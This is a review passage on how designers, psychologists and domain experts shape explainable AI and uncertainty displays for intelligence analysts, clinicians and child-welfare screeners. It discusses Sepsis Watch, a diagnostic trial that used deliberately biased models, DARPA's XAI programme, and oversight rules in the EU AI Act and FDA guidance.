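In *Yes, No, Maybe So*, Dreslin and Baweja (2025) of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory plan to study analysts before AI becomes part of their work. A US government office for nuclear non-proliferation research supported them. Engineers are developing tools for such analysts from foundation models, which are large models that developers can adapt to many tasks.

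The researchers plan to interview analysts from four national laboratories. The analysts will describe how they handle uncertainty now, then comment on model outputs that express it in different ways. The plan was still under ethical review in July 2025, and the report contains no results.

Analysts and AI researchers may mean different things by "uncertainty". An analyst may call a report uncertain because she suspects the source is lying. A model's uncertainty score may only describe how much its answers vary, so improving the score would not address her doubt. If engineers learned this during development, they could try to measure something else.

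The interviews can show what analysts understand and prefer, but not which display improves their decisions. Dreslin and Baweja leave that to a later experiment, which would measure trust, reliance and accuracy under different displays. They also suggest following analysts over time, because a single interview cannot show how their views change with experience.

Their literature review cites work by Bedué and Fritzsche, who found that certification increased novices' trust in AI but could lower experts' trust if it looked like marketing. Certificates under the British accreditation proposal would therefore need to come with test results that experts can examine.

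### Marking doubtful words in a summary

Design researchers at North Carolina State University worked on the narrower problem of how to show an intelligence analyst which parts of an AI-written summary to doubt. *Addressing Uncertainty in LLM Outputs for Trust Calibration* (Armstrong, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) describes the 12-month project, which the US Department of Defense funded. Every two weeks, the designers met language analysts, computer scientists and psychologists from the Laboratory for Analytic Sciences, a research partnership between government, universities and industry.

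The team began with an existing list of types of uncertainty in scientific data, such as missing values and imprecise measurements. The list did not suit summaries of conversations, so the team wrote a new one:

- **Meaning:** the model misunderstands a technical term or an unusual word.
- **Reference:** it connects a word such as "he" or "there" to the wrong person or place.
- **Conjecture:** it fills a gap with an assumption.
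- **Credibility:** it takes a joke or an apparent lie seriously.
- **Evidence:** it makes a claim that none of the available sources supports.

In an invented transcript, a speaker mentions "the Avalon secretary". Five minutes of the recording are unintelligible, and then another speaker says that "he" plans an ultimatum. A summary stating that the Secretary of Labor is preparing an ultimatum would contain reference uncertainty, because "he" could be anyone. Even "Labor" is a guess, based on an earlier mention of union bosses. But a summary stating that "he" can't be identified because of the gap would be accurate, and the analyst would have no reason to doubt it, even though she still wouldn't know who "he" was.

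The designers produced about 150 ways to mark uncertain text and narrowed them to eight, including strikethrough, fading, blurring and wavy underlines. They wanted marks that showed at a glance how severe the problem was and still made sense on reflection. The text also had to remain readable, and a web browser had to be able to display the marks.

The project then changed direction when the designers asked the analysts what they would do about a doubtful passage. The analysts listed seven actions, such as opening the source, questioning the model or searching elsewhere. A mark alone would not help with any of these, so Armstrong and colleagues proposed a system with three AI agents. One helps the analyst with her query, another writes the summary, and a third flags doubtful passages and answers questions about them. The analyst makes the final check.

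The team built a scripted simulation and three videos, without a working AI. Armstrong and colleagues state that nobody has validated the eight designs or the five types of uncertainty. The proposed system also depends on the third agent finding the errors.

The available evidence about the designs is mostly opinion. In *Developing visual conventions for explainable LLM outputs in intelligence analysis summaries*, the designer Rebecca Planchart reports that analysts preferred simple marks such as strikethrough and transparency. But readers usually assume a crossed-out sentence is wrong, so an analyst might discard one that is probably true. Villavicencio and colleagues had already found that shading a model's uncertain words could make people agree with its wrong answers more often.

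*Visualizing versus verbalizing uncertainty in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Witt and De Werd, 2025) tested simpler displays on analysts, comparing standard probability terms with marks that varied in darkness or thickness. Analysts were more sensitive to differences in probability with words than with thickness, but words had no such advantage over darkness. According to Dreslin and Baweja, the analysts were inconsistent with every format. Two of the eight designs vary the transparency and weight of letters, which are similar to darkness and thickness, so analysts might well read them inconsistently too.

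### Sepsis Watch and the work of nurses

Sepsis Watch estimates which emergency patients at Duke University Hospital in North Carolina are developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Clinicians and engineers at Duke built the tool together, and the hospital put it into daily use in November 2018. *"The Human Body Is a Black Box"* (Sendak, Elish and colleagues, 2020) describes the work.

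Emergency doctors already received many computer alerts, so the team had the hospital's rapid response nurses watch the scores on a dashboard and phone the doctor about high-risk patients. The doctor still decided on the diagnosis and treatment.

Elish and Watkins, social scientists who studied the system in use, report in *Repairing Innovation* (2020) that the nurses had to do work that nobody had fully planned. They had to persuade doctors, who rank above them, to act on a score that neither group could explain. To do this, they looked for supporting details in the patient's record and learned how and when to call the doctors. The system depended on this work, but a test of the model's accuracy would not have measured it.

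Sendak, Elish and colleagues doubt that clinicians need an explanation of a model's internal reasoning to trust it, which challenges part of Tomsett and colleagues' argument. At Duke, they put more weight on defining the medical problem carefully, respecting doctors' judgement and keeping in contact with users after launch. This approach suits a hospital where the same people work together for years, but a coalition analyst using a system for the first time has no such relationships to rely on.

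The Duke team also designed a one-page "Model Facts" label for clinicians, similar to the information sheet that comes with a medicine. It covers what the model predicts, how well it performed, how to use it and when not to. Sendak, Gao and colleagues (2020) introduced the label in *Presenting Machine Learning Model Information to Clinical End Users with Model Facts Labels*, but they did not test whether it improved clinicians' decisions.

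Such a label needs local figures. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (Borra, Dey and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 5,478 prostate scans from 13 European centres. When researchers tested models on scans from a different manufacturer's machines or made with a different procedure, the average AUROC fell by 0.05. A hospital that copied another hospital's label could therefore overstate how well the model works on its own scanners. Valan and colleagues (2025) checked Sepsis Watch's predictions in another health system, which provides useful evidence about the model but does not show how doctors there would respond to it.

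### A trial that measured clinicians' decisions

For *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues from medicine, computer science and HCI asked 457 hospital clinicians to judge whether patients described in written cases had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Each case included a chest X-ray. Some cases also came with an AI prediction, and some of those predictions had a heatmap. The researchers deliberately made some of the models biased, for example by having one associate old age with pneumonia.

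| What clinicians saw | Change in diagnostic accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| No AI | – (73.0% correct) |
| Ordinary AI prediction | +2.9 |
| Ordinary AI prediction and heatmap | +4.4 |
| Biased AI prediction | −11.3 |
| Biased AI prediction and heatmap | −9.1 |

The biased models' heatmaps highlighted parts of the image unrelated to the disease, which should have warned clinicians. The clinicians still followed the wrong predictions, and the small improvement with heatmaps could be due to chance. They worked from written cases without examining patients, so the results may differ on a ward.

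Some displays direct experts' attention to difficult cases. Dreslin and Baweja cite a 2020 study by Schaekermann and colleagues, who built a medical assistant that flagged cases on which experts were likely to disagree and gave arguments for conflicting answers. With this assistant, experts reviewed a larger share of the contentious cases than with a conventional one.

### Explanations for child-welfare workers

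When someone reports a concern about a child, a social worker must decide whether the agency should investigate. Some US counties give the worker a risk score from 1 to 20, which a model calculates from administrative records. She cannot tell from the score alone whether the model used the facts that worry her.

Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) worked with these screeners on a tool called *Sibyl*. The team included machine learning researchers, visualisation specialists and an economist who had helped develop such risk models. Screeners said they had trouble trusting the score and knowing what to do when they disagreed with it. They also objected to reducing a family's situation to a number.

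The researchers tried several kinds of explanation and concentrated on the one the screeners found most promising, a list of the factors that raised or lowered a child's score. They also had to change the wording, though not the underlying prediction, because a data scientist may be content with a coded variable marked "true" or "false", but a screener needs a plain statement about the child or family.

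The team evaluated *Sibyl* with 12 non-experts and 13 experts. Their feedback helped the team improve the display, but the studies were too small and short to show whether investigations reached the right families. This would be hard to establish even with a large trial, because an agency may never learn whether a child it did not investigate was in danger, and an investigation can itself change what happens to the family.

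### DARPA's Explainable AI programme

The US defence research agency DARPA tried to build collaboration into its Explainable AI programme, which ran from 2017 to 2021. It funded 11 technical teams to develop models and explanations, and a separate group of psychologists to gather theories of explanation and advise on how to measure whether explanations worked. The Naval Research Laboratory helped evaluate the results.

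*DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) Program* (2021), by Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, reviews the program's work. Users generally preferred systems that explained their decisions. But explanations improved users' performance only when the task was hard enough for them to need help, and explanations that took a lot of effort to understand could make performance worse. Explanations tended to be more useful when the AI was wrong. In one project, people trusted a system more when they could also give it advice. Gunning and colleagues conclude that no single form of explanation suits every user and task.

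These findings agree with much of the later research, but they come from different systems and experiments, so they do not show how much the psychologists contributed. To measure that, DARPA would have had to give some teams the same money and tasks without access to the psychologists. The retrospective also reports that researchers tend to stay within their own fields and often need a push to work with people in other fields. DARPA could provide that push because it controlled the funding.

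### Legal requirements for human oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as appropriate, the people responsible must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and overrule or stop the system. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* in the National Law Review, an amendment that entered into force in July 2026 delayed the Act's duties for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses that the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

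Article 14 gives companies a reason to consult people who understand human judgement. But it does not prescribe an experiment showing that users catch the system's errors, and a company might try to meet the requirement with a training slide about automation bias. Awareness of the bias may not be enough, as Green argued about earlier oversight policies. The Act also excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not protect the coalition analyst.

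US rules for medical devices come closer to requiring a test. In *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016), the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advises manufacturers to watch representative users carry out the tasks where a mistake could cause serious harm. It recommends testing at least 15 people from each distinct user group, such as nurses or patients.

Fifteen people are enough to find common problems but not rare ones. If each user has a 10% chance of misreading an alert, the chance that all 15 read it correctly is

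0.90¹⁵ ≈ 0.21

so about one test in five would miss the problem completely. For a mistake that 5% of users make, the figure is 46%. These tests also concentrate on safe use. A doctor may read every number correctly and still follow a wrong prediction, as the clinicians in the 2023 trial did.

Explanations can affect whether US device rules apply. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that advises clinicians is not a medical device if they can independently review the basis for its recommendations and need not rely mainly on the software. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify. The exemption gives developers an incentive to show the reasons for their software's recommendations, but a clinician with 30 seconds per patient may never review those reasons, even if they could in principle.

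### What the projects could change and measure

The projects differed in when specialists in users joined and in what they had the power to change.

| Project | When specialists in users joined | What the team could change | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing Institute study | Before the choice of a particular tool | Advice on how to report AI findings | Officials' reactions to invented outputs |
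| Pacific Northwest plan | During development | Recommendations for displays | Nothing by July 2025 |
| Armstrong and colleagues | At the start | Displays and a proposed system | Analysts' opinions of the designs |
| Sepsis Watch | Clinicians at the start, social scientists later | The model, the dashboard and hospital procedures | Predictions and experience of use |
| *Sibyl* | After a risk model existed | The explanations and their wording | Use of the tool and users' opinions |
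| DARPA programme | At the start | Models and explanations | Users' performance in experiments |

The three intelligence projects could not test users' decisions, even though they brought users in early, because none had a working model for people to use. At Duke, the team could move the alert from doctors to nurses because it controlled both the model and the procedure around it. An outside designer could only have suggested that change.

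Funding also influenced what the teams measured. Government bodies interested in using the results funded all three intelligence projects, which gave the researchers access to analysts and officials, but none of the three projects tested decision accuracy. DARPA required user experiments from the start of its programme.

### Obstacles and how teams handled them

**Access to experts.** Analysts and doctors have little spare time. The North Carolina team met its partners every two weeks, which is easier to fit around a job than a long experiment. But the team got its advice from a small group that grew familiar with the designers' ideas, and a newcomer might have found the same screen confusing. The British researchers brought 16 senior officials together for one exercise, so they learned how the officials reacted as a group but could not observe them learning from repeated use.

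Secrecy often prevents outsiders from seeing the data or tools that analysts use. Armstrong and colleagues used invented countries and conversations instead. An earlier student project with the same laboratory, described by the NC State College of Design, used a fictional drone attack on a coffee shop. Invented cases let designers without security clearance take part and publish their work. But the errors in these cases are also invented, so a colleague with security clearance could repeat the test on real material and report only the results.

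Secrecy can also affect how a tool is designed. In *Designing the Future of Intelligence*, Armstrong describes another student project, on reports that analysts must adapt for readers with different security clearances. An explanation that links to its sources may be useful to some readers, but others may not be allowed to see it. They might still learn how many independent sources support a claim, if that number is not also secret.

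Computer scientists can publish new models and designers can publish prototypes, but neither may gain much from a slow test of somebody else's tool. Armstrong and colleagues partly addressed this by producing work useful to several fields, including reusable code for the eight designs and a description of their design process. Others can now test the designs without rebuilding them. The project did not include the experiment itself, but a funder could fill that gap by reserving money for a separate team to run it.

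**Different timescales.** Software can change in weeks, while ethical review, recruitment and publication can take months or years. The North Carolina team found that even its scripted simulation took too long to build for every new idea, so it switched to videos for later designs. Videos are quick to revise, but viewers cannot make decisions with them. Teams can save time by preparing the cases and scoring rules and seeking ethical approval while engineers are still working on the model. They can then test each new version on the same decisions, but will need new participants, because people who have seen the cases may remember the answers.
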